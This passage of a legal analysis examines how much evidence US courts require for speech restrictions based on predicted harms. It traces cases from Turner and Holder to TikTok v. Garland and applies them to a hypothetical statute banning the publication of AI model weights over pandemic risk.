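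The second reason is specific to legislatures, because the Supreme Court said that it defers more to Congress's findings than to an administrative agency's. Under the sample statute, courts would therefore defer more to Congress's general prediction about dangerous models than to the federal evaluator's finding about one developer's model. Stevens also anticipated *Brown* in 1994, when he suggested that findings behind economic rules with incidental effects on speech merit more deference than findings behind content restrictions.

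Even when courts defer to Congress's findings, they require evidence to support them. The must-carry law stated that local television would be "seriously jeopardized," but the plurality in *Turner I* still required the government to provide proof on remand. Similarly, Congress could not satisfy intermediate scrutiny just by stating in section 1 of the sample statute that some models would substantially help a novice. It would need studies or testimony from which a reasonable person could draw that conclusion.

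The government would not necessarily need all of that evidence when the law passed. Kennedy judged Congress's conclusion by the record Congress had, but he also used evidence the parties produced years later to confirm that the conclusion was reasonable. This helps the government when research is moving quickly. It also lets a developer argue that newer results have undermined the original forecast, although the developer would have to show that the forecast was unreasonable, not just doubtful.

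The *Turner* forecast had another advantage because everything in it had already happened many times. Cable systems had dropped stations, stations had lost money as a result, and a few had closed. Congress predicted more of the same, and the 18 months of extra factfinding could fill gaps in the evidence because there were past events to count. Kennedy's remark that Congress need not wait for "the entire harm" fits this case, since part of the harm had already occurred.

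Someone forecasting that a published AI model will lead to a pandemic has no such series to extend. Experiments can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but the government would have to infer the rest from ability and motive, much as Stevens did. His inference was fairly safe because nearly every company wants to make money. But very few people want to start a pandemic, and no one can infer their number from the structure of an industry.

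A forecast about a rare attack is also hard to correct. If Congress had been wrong about television, the industry's figures would eventually have shown it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year without a ban and 1 percent with one. The chance of no attack in ten years would then be about 82 percent without the ban and 90 percent with it. Congress would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without an attack about whether the ban had worked or had been needed.

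In neither *Turner* decision did the Court explain how to treat a forecast of this kind. Such a forecast could meet the "substantial evidence" test, which requires reasonable inferences but not a trend. But a judge might require the kind of evidence that persuaded the majority in 1997, which this forecast lacks.

### *Paxton* and age checks

The *Turner* decisions remain good law. A cable company later asked the Supreme Court to overrule both. The Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, and the Court declined to hear the case. The Court relied on the decisions again in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), when it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires certain commercial websites with sexually explicit material to verify that visitors are at least 18.

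The trial judge had blocked the law, partly because he found "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. Whether those alternatives mattered depended on the level of scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court applied a less demanding test than it had applied in 2004 to a federal law aimed at similar material. Justice Thomas wrote that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age. Any burden on adults was incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applied.

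Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, would have applied strict scrutiny. In a passage that SCOTUSblog quotes, she argued that this standard applies because the law covers speech that the Constitution protects for adults and makes it harder for them to see that speech because of its content. Thomas answered that the earlier strict scrutiny cases involved laws that kept material from adults as well as minors. A developer would point out that a ban on publishing weights also keeps them from the general public, including people with lawful uses for them.

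Once intermediate scrutiny applied, Texas needed little evidence. Thomas used the formula from *Turner II* but did not require a record like the one in that case. He relied mostly on tradition and common practice. Most states already require proof of age from people who buy sexual material in person, as they do for alcohol, and many pornographic websites already used the verification methods that Texas allowed. The challengers objected that other measures would work better and that children could still find such material elsewhere online. The Supreme Court replied that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means and, citing its decision earlier that year in *TikTok v. Garland*, that a law need not cover every source of the harm. In *Brown*, a similar gap in coverage had been enough to defeat California's law.

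The Supreme Court seems to have required less evidence in *Paxton* than it did for Congress's forecast about cable in *Turner II* because the problem was familiar. Courts had accepted since 1968 that states may shield children from sexual material without proving that it harms them, and checking identification is an old way of doing it. Texas was asking the justices to apply that settled judgment to a new medium. A government lawyer could cite *Paxton* as proof that intermediate scrutiny now demands little more than common sense, but Congress would have no comparable tradition behind a ban on model weights. *Turner II* is therefore the better guide to how much evidence a court would expect.

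## Harms with no track record

In the *Turner* cases, the government could eventually count the stations that cable companies had dropped. When there is no such record, the closest thing to a rule comes from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), a U.S. Supreme Court case about campaign contributions. Missouri had capped contributions to candidates for state office at between $275 and $1,075, depending on the office. A political action committee and Zev David Fredman, a candidate for state auditor, sued, arguing that Fredman needed larger contributions to compete. They won in the appeals court because Missouri had not shown that contributions above the limits caused "genuine problems."

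The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Souter wrote that the evidence needed to satisfy heightened scrutiny "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification." He thought the fear that large contributions corrupt politicians was neither novel nor implausible. The Court had accepted that fear in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), after abuses in the 1972 election, so Missouri needed little new evidence. A state senator swore that large contributions had "the real potential to buy votes." A newspaper questioned why the state treasurer had moved most of Missouri's banking to a bank that gave the treasurer's campaign $20,000. There had also been a few scandals, and 74 percent of voters had backed even stricter limits.

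Souter wrote that the Court had never accepted "mere conjecture," and that Missouri might have needed more evidence if the challengers had cast real doubt on its case. They had cited studies finding that contributions do not change politicians' positions, but other studies disagreed, and Souter held the conflict against the challengers. In *Brown*, a similar conflict counted against the state. The cases differ partly because contribution limits face a milder test than strict scrutiny, under which they must be "closely drawn" to serve a "sufficiently important interest."

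### A novel event with a plausible mechanism

Souter's rule is hard to apply to an AI-assisted pandemic. The harm would be novel, since no one has ever caused a pandemic with an AI model's help, but many experts find the mechanism plausible. Beginners often fail at laboratory work because they have no experienced colleague to ask, and a model might answer their questions instead. Missouri's justification was both familiar and plausible, so Souter did not have to explain how much evidence the government needs when a justification is plausible but new.

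The answer may depend on how broadly a judge describes the justification. A government lawyer would say the forecast is that criminals will use technical instructions to commit crimes, which is an old problem. The developer's lawyer would describe the same forecast as someone starting a pandemic with published model weights, which has never happened. *Shrink Missouri* gives the government some support, because the Court let Missouri rely on evidence from federal elections held two decades earlier.

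Plausibility is also hard to judge. The forecast comes true only if a novice gets useful advice from the model, carries out the laboratory work, and wants to kill a great many people. An expert might find the first of these plausible and doubt the second. Judges could use ordinary experience to assess Missouri's fear that money would buy favors, but they have no such experience of virology and would have to rely on experts, although the majority in *Chiles* warned against deferring to expert consensus.

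### Campaigning near the polls

Even under strict scrutiny, a state can sometimes justify restricting speech with little evidence. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law against seeking votes or displaying campaign materials within 100 feet of a polling place's entrance. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that the state's only witness explained why Tennessee needed restrictions inside the polling place but gave no reason for the ban outside.

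Justice Blackmun, writing for four justices, relied on history instead. In the nineteenth century, political parties printed their own ballots in distinctive colors, so anyone who had bought a vote could watch the voter put the right ballot in the box. Party workers also staged sham fights to scare off elderly and timid voters. States responded with the secret ballot and restricted zones around the polls, and by 1992 all 50 limited access to the area. Blackmun concluded that "a long history, a substantial consensus, and simple common sense" justified some restricted zone. Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote, but he thought strict scrutiny did not apply because the area around a polling place is not a traditional site of public debate.

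Blackmun also explained why Tennessee could not offer better proof. Most states had adopted these laws in the 1890s, long before they held extensive hearings on election rules. The laws had been in force for so long that no witness could describe what would happen without them. He added that voter intimidation and fraud succeed because they are hard to detect.

Blackmun also cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munro v. Socialist Workers Party* (1986). Washington State kept minor-party candidates off the general election ballot unless they won at least 1 percent of the primary vote. The state had no record of crowded ballots confusing voters, but the Court did not require one. Blackmun read the case to mean that legislatures may respond to possible problems in elections "with foresight" if the response is reasonable and does not significantly limit constitutional rights.

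The government would have difficulty using that phrase to defend the sample statute, because a footnote in *Burson* confines the relaxed burden of proof to speech that threatens to interfere with the act of voting itself. For other election rules, states need "more specific findings." Blackmun gave weight to Tennessee's interest in protecting another constitutional right, the right to vote, and his opinion also depended on how small the restricted area was.

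The larger difference is that the harm in *Burson* had a track record. Voters had faced bribery and threats for decades before the laws were passed, and afterward it was hard to tell whether the abuses would return without them. There has never been an AI-assisted pandemic to provide similar evidence. Stevens thought even Tennessee's history proved too little, because the secret ballot might have ended the abuses by itself and every court that had heard evidence about similar zones had found them unnecessary. If he was right, a century of consensus was mistaken, and a new ban on publishing model weights would have no such consensus behind it.

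### Judges who ask for money

In 2009, Lanell Williams-Yulee sought campaign donations while running for county judge in Tampa, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*. Florida bars judicial candidates from personally asking for money. In 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts applied strict scrutiny but accepted that public confidence in judges does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record." He did not require Florida to prove that the rule preserved this confidence. Williams-Yulee had conceded that the state's interest was compelling.

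Roberts agreed with the dissenters that bans on judicial candidates personally asking for donations have no long history, but he said this did not matter. He relied more on the kind of harm Florida wanted to prevent, an appearance of favoritism that arises as soon as a judge asks a lawyer for money, even if neither does anything improper afterward. Judges may not favor their supporters even to the extent that politicians may. The rule also restricted only "a narrow slice of speech," because candidates could still discuss any issue and have their campaign committees ask for donations.

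Roberts may have exaggerated how hard public confidence is to document. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, cited surveys in which voters overwhelmingly said that contributions influence judges' decisions. Those surveys did not isolate the effect of a personal request, but better ones could have tried to. A pandemic would be a weak case for the same leniency, because it is a physical event that anyone could document if it happened, and because a stranger would have to do a great deal of difficult and criminal work between the publication of model weights and the first infection.

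### Missing evidence in *Cruz*

Roberts was much less forgiving in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022). A federal law barred campaigns from using more than $250,000 raised after an election to repay the candidate's own loans. Its defenders feared that donors could buy favors from someone who had just won office, because the repayments went to the candidate personally. Senator Cruz lent his 2018 campaign $260,000, deliberately let the last $10,000 go unrepaid, and sued.

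In *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on using post-election contributions to repay candidates' personal loans to their campaigns. The six justices in the majority did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because they thought the law failed either way. Roberts wrote that when the government restricts speech to prevent an "anticipated harm," it has to point to record evidence or legislative findings. The government could not name a single case in which such a repayment had bought an official favor, although most states had no similar limit.

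The rest of the evidence had gaps. In a poll taken for the lawsuit, 81 percent of people thought it likely that donors who give after an election expect a favor, but the poll did not ask about donors who give beforehand. A study found that politicians in debt were more likely to switch their votes after contributions from special interests. The study could not distinguish corrupt bargains from ordinary influence, which the government may not restrict. Roberts refused to defer to Congress on such a thin record, especially since the law may have protected sitting members from wealthy challengers.

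Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, invoked the sliding scale from *Shrink Missouri*. She saw nothing novel or implausible in the idea that people do things for money, and thought corrupt bargains were almost impossible to prove. Among her examples were Ohio law firms that gave almost $200,000 to help a new attorney general recoup personal loans and later received state contracts worth nearly $10 million in legal fees. Roberts regarded such reports as evidence of influence at most. He quoted Souter's line about conjecture but did not apply the sliding scale. He also defined the justification more narrowly than Kagan did, asking whether this kind of repayment had corrupted any politicians rather than whether money corrupts them in general.

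The sample statute would have at least one advantage over the law in *Cruz*, because section 1 contains formal findings, while the loan limit had only a few senators' remarks. But a developer would still make Cruz's main argument, since companies have published open-weight models for years and no one has used one to start a pandemic. The government could answer that earlier models were less capable, so their record is weak evidence about the next one. In *Cruz*, by contrast, most states allowed exactly the repayments that Congress feared. The government's answer works for a model well beyond anything already public. It is weaker for a model that only matches what people can already download, although a few years without an attack would not prove much about so rare an event.

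### Waiting for a catastrophe

A government lawyer might also object that requiring a past case means waiting for a catastrophe. If Congress has to wait for proof about campaign loans, some corruption may go unchecked, but Congress can later pass a better-documented law. Waiting for proof about a pandemic could mean waiting until millions of people had died, and the published model weights could not then be recalled.

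Benjamin (2000), in *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment*, proposes a rule that would allow for such cases. Courts would presume that a speech restriction based on a predicted harm is invalid. The government could overcome the presumption only if the court independently found that substantial, irreparable harm was likely. Benjamin thinks neither legislatures nor courts predict well, so he would require both to be convinced rather than have judges defer to the legislature. A pandemic would easily count as irreparable. Likelihood would be harder to establish, and a judge who thought an attack improbable would have to strike down the restriction, however terrible the attack would be.

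The objection that courts should not wait for a catastrophe is a good argument against requiring a past one, but it does not show that the government should need no evidence. An inspector who measures cracks in a bridge can close it before it falls. *Turner II* let Congress act before the whole harm had occurred, and even in *Cruz* the majority asked for "record evidence or legislative findings," which can exist before a disaster happens.

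A broader rule that excused the government from proof whenever proof is impossible would allow bans on almost any speech that someone could connect to a frightening enough story. Suppose Congress banned radio messages aimed at other stars because a hostile civilization might hear one and destroy humanity. The ban would survive because no one could show that this harm was likely or unlikely. The rule would even favor vague fears over precise ones, since precise fears are easier to test. Requiring the fear to be plausible would help only a little, because judges have no good way to rule out a danger that nobody can investigate.

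This is a convincing reason not to excuse the government from producing any evidence at all, but courts could still excuse it from producing evidence that no one could gather and require the rest. Several of the decisions fit that narrower approach. Florida's accountancy board lost *Edenfield* when it could have studied how accountants behaved, and the government lost *Cruz* when most states offered a ready comparison. Tennessee did not have to show what modern elections would be like without restricted zones, but there was ample evidence of the abuses that led to them. However, the Supreme Court has not adopted this approach as a rule, and *Brown* does not fit it well, because the majority did not answer Justice Alito's concern about evidence that no one could realistically obtain.

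### Experiments before the harm

Researchers can gather evidence about an AI-assisted pandemic in advance, for example by running controlled experiments that compare novices with and without a model's help. These experiments are valuable partly because their results might go against the government, whereas no experiment could undercut Congress's case for banning messages to the stars. Under Souter's rule, finding that the model helped novices a lot would make the mechanism more plausible, though the event would be as novel as before. If the model made no difference in a well-run experiment, the mechanism would look less plausible.

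Experiments would also make it harder for either side to rely on the absence of evidence. If Congress passed the sample statute without commissioning any, a developer could fairly say that Congress had skipped a test it could have run. If several good experiments found a large effect, the developer could no longer dismiss the whole forecast as conjecture. If the results were mixed, the outcome would depend on the level of scrutiny the court applied.

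Some of the evidence could become outdated during litigation. Almost four years passed between Cruz's 2018 campaign and the Supreme Court's decision. After a similar delay, the model used in an experiment might be far less capable than the one a developer wanted to publish. The evaluator's tests would be up to date, but Congress's general prediction would still depend on older studies.

An experiment cannot show whether anyone who gained the ability to cause a catastrophe would use it. The government could cite past attempts at biological attack as evidence that some people would. For current threats, it would probably rely on intelligence agencies, which may refuse to reveal their evidence in open court. Judges would then have to decide whether to take officials' word about those threats.

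## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: accepting an official prediction

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), six U.S. Supreme Court justices largely accepted officials' prediction that teaching peaceful methods to terrorist groups would help those groups commit violence. The case concerned a 1996 federal law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to any foreign group the Secretary of State has designated as a terrorist organization. The ban covers money, explosives, "training" (instruction in a specific skill) and "expert advice or assistance" (advice based on specialized knowledge). At the time of the decision, violators faced up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew of the group's designation or its terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to further the terrorism.

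The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, had been working with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group seeking a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey. Cole (2012), who represented the plaintiffs, writes in *The First Amendment's Borders* that the project taught the PKK to file human rights complaints at the United Nations and helped it make peace overtures to the Turkish government. In 1997 the Secretary of State designated the PKK and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which was fighting for a Tamil state in Sri Lanka, as foreign terrorist organizations. The project, its president and several supporters of the Tamil cause sued the next year.

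The plaintiffs wanted to teach PKK members how to settle disputes through international law and how to petition bodies such as the United Nations. They also wanted to advocate politically for Kurds and Tamils. Some had planned to teach the LTTE how to claim tsunami aid and to help it negotiate peace. Sri Lanka's army defeated the LTTE in 2009, before the justices heard the case, so they did not rule on those plans.

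Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito. Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. Both sides accepted that preventing terrorism was an interest of the highest order. They disagreed about whether the plaintiffs' lessons would make terrorism more likely, and about how much evidence the government needed to show that they would.

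### "A more demanding standard"

The government asked for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, but no justice agreed. The plaintiffs could share general knowledge with the PKK but would commit a crime by teaching it a specific skill, so the law restricted their speech because of its content. Roberts wrote that the Court had to apply "a more demanding standard" than intermediate scrutiny, quoting a flag-burning case.

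Roberts did not name that standard. His majority opinion never calls it "strict scrutiny," and he did not ask whether a less restrictive law would have worked as well. *Humanitarian Law Project and the Supreme Court's Construction of Terrorism* (Said, 2011) points out that the term is missing, whereas the commentary on Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) page states that the law survived strict scrutiny. Cole calls the test "deferential strict scrutiny." In *Williams-Yulee*, Roberts later cited *Holder* as one of the rare cases in which a speech restriction had satisfied strict scrutiny. In 2010, though, the Court committed only to a standard stricter than the *Turner* test, and then accepted much thinner evidence than the government had produced in *Turner II*.

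### From a law class to an attack

The majority began with Congress's 1996 finding that foreign terrorist groups are so tainted by their crimes that "any contribution to such an organization facilitates that conduct." The plaintiffs argued that "contribution" meant money. Roberts replied that the same law banned much more than money. Congress had also repealed an exception for humanitarian aid to people not directly involved in terrorism, which suggested that it had considered and rejected the idea that peaceful aid is harmless.

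The government's other main evidence was an affidavit from Kenneth McKune, a State Department official. McKune wrote that any material support was "highly likely" to end up benefiting a group's terrorism, whatever the giver intended. The majority drew on the finding, the affidavit and some inferences of its own to describe several ways a class on international law could contribute to violence.

One way the Court said support could further terrorism was by freeing a group's resources. If a donor pays for a clinic, the group can spend its own money on weapons instead. McKune wrote that terrorist groups do not keep charitable and violent spending apart, and that some had used money raised for charity to buy arms and explosives. He also wrote that the PKK and the LTTE had not respected the line between humanitarian and violent activities. This is reasonable evidence about money, but free training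 saves a group money only if the group would otherwise have paid for it. As Cole notes, the Court cited no evidence that the PKK was spending anything on human rights training.

Roberts also thought the PKK might misuse the lessons themselves. It could negotiate to buy time and then resume its attacks, or use its knowledge of international institutions to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt." To support the first possibility, he cited a book describing how the PKK had suspended its armed struggle and later returned to it. According to Cole, the book does not indicate that the PKK had called the ceasefire in bad faith or used any training in negotiation. Roberts added that petitions for "relief" might bring in money, which the PKK could spend on violence. Breyer answered that "relief" in the plaintiffs' filings referred to recognition under the Geneva Conventions.

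The most specific evidence of misuse was an incident McKune described, in which the UN refugee agency had to close a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq after the PKK took control of it. Roberts inferred that advice on working with the United Nations could have helped the PKK exploit the camp. The incident shows that the PKK was willing to abuse a humanitarian institution, although it apparently did so without the plaintiffs' advice.

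Roberts also argued that outside support gives a terrorist group legitimacy, which helps it survive, recruit members and raise funds. McKune wrote that some groups use their social and political wings to recruit people for attacks, and a book about Hamas described a similar overlap. These sources support the claim that a group's political wing can help its violent one, but they do not show that lessons from American lawyers give a group more legitimacy or that the added legitimacy brings in recruits.

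The majority also argued that American support for these groups would strain alliances and so weaken joint efforts against terrorism. Congress had found that fighting terrorism requires international cooperation, and McKune wrote that some designated groups had attacked NATO allies. Roberts predicted that Turkey, a NATO member, would "react sharply" to Americans helping the PKK for any purpose. He noted that Turkey prosecutes the PKK's supporters even when they support lawful activities, but he cited no Turkish complaint about training by Americans. Still, diplomats can judge an ally's likely reaction better than courts can.

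The strongest evidence concerned the groups' violence. McKune attributed more than 22,000 deaths to the PKK's insurgency. In January 1996, an LTTE truck bomb at the central bank in Colombo killed 100 people and injured more than 1,400. The plaintiffs disputed whether their teaching would add to the danger of terrorism, not the danger itself. On the effect of their teaching, the government had offered only general statements about support of all kinds.

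### The pieces in the puzzle

Roberts accepted those general statements because threats change, information about them is hard to obtain, and the effects of particular conduct are hard to assess. He wrote that conclusions in this area "must often be based on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." He also reasoned that Congress and the executive branch know more about national security than judges, who do not receive daily briefings on new threats.

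Chief Justice Roberts also stressed that the law was preventive, since it punishes aid that makes attacks more likely rather than the attacks themselves. When the government tries to prevent imminent harm in foreign affairs and national security, he wrote, it "is not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its factual conclusions. He called Breyer's demand for specific facts "a dangerous requirement."

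Despite the puzzle sentence, Roberts required the government to produce evidence, and he described the evidence in *Holder* as persuasive. He also denied that the Court was deferring to the government about what the First Amendment means. In principle this resembles *Turner*, where judges set the legal standard and deferred to Congress on the facts, but the *Holder* Court checked the facts far less. The *Turner II* majority examined figures on dropped stations and lost revenue, while the *Holder* majority accepted an official's conclusion without asking for the data behind it. Roberts also never explained why any harm from lessons in international law would be "imminent."

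Chief Justice Roberts was confident partly because Congress had written the law carefully. It applied to a limited list of groups, each of which could challenge its designation in court. Congress had added narrower definitions after lower courts found some of the terms too vague, and it did not restrict advocacy by speakers acting independently of a listed group.

### Breyer's demand for specific evidence

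Breyer agreed that courts should often defer to the government on foreign affairs. He thought strict scrutiny applied, but said the ban on the plaintiffs' activities would probably fail any reasonable First Amendment test, including the one in *Turner*. He mainly asked how, precisely, a ban on these lessons would help prevent terrorism.

On the claim that support frees up a group's resources for violence, Justice Breyer pointed out that McKune's affidavit referred to "funds," "financing" and "goods," and that Congress had mostly been concerned with the same things. Nobody had explained how the PKK could divert a lesson on petitioning the United Nations as it could divert cash. The majority answered in a footnote that he had missed the point, because support for a group's lawful activities helps it attract money and goods. That answer depends on the argument that support gives the group legitimacy,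 so it adds no separate evidence about resources.

Breyer objected that the legitimacy argument had "no natural stopping place." Almost any speech supporting a group makes it look more respectable, and praise from an independent speaker may do this better than praise the group arranges. During the Cold War, the Court had protected people who joined the Communist Party for its peaceful activities, even though Congress had found that the party sought to overthrow the government by force. Their membership presumably gave the party some legitimacy too.

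Roberts replied that Congress had chosen a natural stopping place by banning only support given to a designated group or coordinated with it. This limits how much speech the law restricts, but it does not prove the legitimacy argument. If respectability helps terrorists recruit, a law that permits independent endorsements, which are the most convincing kind, will prevent little recruitment.

Breyer also argued that students can put almost any knowledge to bad use, so if informed speculation about misuse were enough, the government could ban teaching any subject whenever national security was involved. Roberts accused him of considering only the possible benefits of the training, and asked whether Congress would have had to let Americans train Japan's government in using international organizations during World War II. The example shows that Congress can sometimes forbid harmless-looking help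 to an enemy, but the United States was at war with Japan, so nobody had to predict whether helping its government would harm Americans.

Breyer would have interpreted the law more narrowly instead of striking it down. When the support was only speech or association, the government would have had to prove that the defendant intended to help terrorism or knew that the support was significantly likely to do so. He would have sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test to the plaintiffs' plans.

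### Limits on the holding

The Court upheld the ban only as it applied to the training the plaintiffs had described. It did not decide whether their political advocacy was protected, because Roberts thought the plaintiffs had said too little about what the advocacy would involve and how closely they would coordinate it with the groups. Breyer disagreed, citing detailed descriptions in the plaintiffs' complaints and affidavits.

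Roberts wrote that other applications of the law, and other laws about speech and terrorism, might still violate the First Amendment. He said the Court was not suggesting that the government could ban independent speech, even if it proved that the speech benefited foreign terrorist groups, or that Congress could extend the same ban to support for domestic groups.

The protection for independent speech matters most for publication. Suppose one of the plaintiffs posted a guide to petitioning the UN online, without any contact with the PKK. PKK members could learn much of what a class would have taught them, but on the majority's reading of the law the author would have committed no crime. A developer who publishes a model's weights for everyone is more like the author of that guide than like someone teaching a class of PKK members.

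### Critics and defenders

One of Cole's main complaints is that the Court didn't send the case back for more evidence. The government had defended the law only under intermediate scrutiny, and the lower courts had treated McKune's affidavit as irrelevant, so no one had tested his claims. In *Turner I*, the Court applied a more lenient standard and still sent the case back, even though Congress had held three years of hearings. Cole writes that before passing the material support law, Congress heard no evidence about the effect of contributions on any terrorist organization.

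Cole also argues that the Court went beyond deference by relying on predictions that neither Congress nor the executive branch had made. For example, the justices came up with the idea that the PKK would use negotiation lessons to buy time. Cole is hardly neutral, but Breyer made the same point, and it is hard to rebut. If courts defer because officials know more than judges, that reason does not apply to predictions the judges made themselves.

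Said focuses on the quality of the evidence. McKune's 1998 affidavit was 12 years old when the Court relied on it. In the meantime, Turkey had captured and imprisoned the PKK's leader, and the LTTE had lost its war. Said also objects that the Court used Hamas as a model for all 49 groups then on the list. He somewhat overstates this, because McKune did discuss the PKK and the LTTE, though very little of that discussion concerned training. More broadly, Said objects that the Court treated an ally's security as America's own, since neither group was fighting the United States. The majority did note that both groups' attacks had harmed American citizens.

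Huq (2012), in *Preserving Political Speech from Ourselves and Others*, compares *Holder* with cases in which the same Court had demanded strong evidence for limits on campaign spending. He considers several explanations for the difference and finds none sufficient. Courts review limits on coordinated campaign spending less strictly than limits on independent spending, but even the milder test requires a close fit between a law and its aim, and Huq thinks the Court in *Holder* showed only that the government's theory was plausible. *Shrink Missouri*'s rule about novelty and plausibility also explains little of the difference, since terrorism and political corruption are both old problems.

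Huq also doubts that the stakes explain the difference. He reports that only 118 of about 98,000 terrorist incidents worldwide since 1978 killed more than 100 people. Very deadly attacks are therefore rare, but they could still do great damage overall, because a single attack can kill thousands. His doubts about official expertise are more persuasive. The government made serious security mistakes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and politicians can exploit fear of foreign threats for partisan gain. The majority discussed the advantages of trusting officials but none of these risks.

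The best defense of *Holder* is that the law restricted little speech. In *Humanitarian Law Project v. Reno* (2000), an earlier stage of the lawsuit, the Ninth Circuit observed that the plaintiffs could join the groups, promote their political goals and even praise their use of terrorism. A government trying to suppress an idea would be unlikely to allow this. The ban also applied only to dealings with organizations that had a record of violence and could challenge their designation in court.

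Terrorist organizations hide their finances and plans, so detailed public proof is hard to obtain. Some may also exploit legal institutions, as Roberts feared. Peter Margulies, whose argument Said summarizes, contends that Hamas manipulates international law for terrorist ends, although he admits that the Court's sources on this point did not meet scholarly standards.

Cole thinks the Court got the case wrong, but he adds to the defense of its decision. The government can audit a domestic group, freeze its assets and prosecute its members, but many foreign groups are beyond its reach. Cutting them off from American help is more like a diplomatic sanction, and courts have long given the government more freedom in diplomacy. Censoring domestic groups is also more dangerous to democracy, because those groups can threaten the power of the officials who censor them. Cole concludes that the least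 damaging reading of *Holder* confines it to cases that combine national security, a foreign group and speech coordinated with that group.

These points justify some deference about how the PKK operated, but they do not explain why the Court could not have asked the government for a newer affidavit that dealt with training.

### *Holder* and *Brown*

A year later, California lost *Brown* because it had not proved that violent video games harm minors. The majority did not discuss *Holder*, so reconciling the two decisions involves some guesswork. The voting explains part of the contrast. Only Scalia and Kennedy were in both majorities. Ginsburg and Sotomayor found the government's evidence too weak in both cases. Kagan, the fifth member of the *Brown* majority, had argued *Holder* for the government as Solicitor General. Breyer found the evidence too weak in *Holder* but sufficient in *Brown*.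 He weighed the burden on speech in each case, and he considered a limit on sales to minors much less serious than prison for teaching human rights law.

The most convincing differences between the two cases are the subject and the decision-maker. Roberts tied his deference to national security and foreign affairs, and he could point out that Congress and the State Department agreed. California's legislature was regulating children's entertainment and had no comparable access to secret information. Judges also had less reason to excuse gaps in California's evidence, because psychologists can study how games affect children, while few outsiders can examine the PKK's accounts.

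The two governments also feared violence from different groups. *Holder* concerned organizations with a long record of killing, so the federal government had to show only that outside help would strengthen them. California made a claim about minors in general, few of whom had ever been violent.

The amount of evidence cannot explain why the two cases came out differently. California lost *Brown* despite a large, though disputed, body of research on its side, while the government won *Holder* without any study of whether training helps terrorists. The preventive purpose cannot explain the difference either, since California was also trying to prevent harm. Difficulty of proof is also not enough, because the *Brown* majority did not relax its standard even though Alito warned that conclusive evidence might be unobtainable.

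The two majorities also treated similar features of the laws in opposite ways. The *Brown* majority took California's failure to restrict cartoons with similar effects as a sign that the state was not serious about the harm. The *Holder* majority counted it in the law's favor that Congress allowed independent advocacy, even though such advocacy might confer as much legitimacy as coordinated advocacy. The *Brown* majority also faulted California for not showing a direct causal link, whereas the harm feared in *Holder* depended on several further choices by the PKK and others. The penalty in *Holder* was also far heavier and the speech closer to politics, which would normally call for more proof.

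In effect, uncertainty counted against California in *Brown* and against the speakers in *Holder*. National security and official expertise best explain the difference, but the expertise argument holds only to the extent that officials know more than others about the fact in dispute. Intelligence agencies may well know more than anyone else about who is planning a biological attack. They have less of an advantage in judging how much a published AI model would help a novice in a laboratory, because outside researchers can test that, much as psychologists could test the effects of video games.

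## How far national-security deference reaches

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Holder* again in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law that could shut down TikTok, an app with more than 170 million American users. The law made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from January 19 unless its parent company ByteDance, which has operations in China, first gave up control of the American operation. TikTok, ByteDance and some of the app's users had challenged the law.

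### China and TikTok's data

Officials predicted that China would exploit its power over ByteDance. It could obtain Americans' data and use it to track federal employees, gather material for blackmail and spy on companies. It could also secretly alter what TikTok recommends. The justices were willing to assume that China had not yet obtained any American data through ByteDance, so they treated the data collection as a predicted harm.

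The government had better evidence that China could obtain TikTok's user data than that it would. TikTok collects a great deal of information, including everything in a phone's contact list if the user allows it. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the country's intelligence work. China had also spent years building databases about Americans for its spies, and, according to the government, ByteDance had refused to agree to stop sending user data to China. TikTok's main objection was that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had more efficient ways to get the same information.

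The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law, accepting both predictions as compelling reasons for it. Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny.

The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, which it considered unclear for a law about who controls a company. It then held that the law had to satisfy at most intermediate scrutiny, because protecting data has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok. The Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone, so it did not rule on the prediction about manipulated recommendations, which is much closer to a fear of speech.

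In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court applied the test from *Turner*, asking whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Citing *Holder*, the Court gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect. It found that TikTok had offered "no basis" for calling the government's prediction unreasonable. Unlike the challengers in *Brown*, TikTok had to do more than show that the harm might never happen.

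Still, the U.S. Supreme Court had more evidence in this case than in *Holder*. The evidence concerned one company, one foreign government and particular kinds of data, and officials had spent years negotiating with ByteDance over safeguards. China had already made extensive efforts to collect such data elsewhere, which showed that it wanted them.

### Secret evidence and the separate opinions

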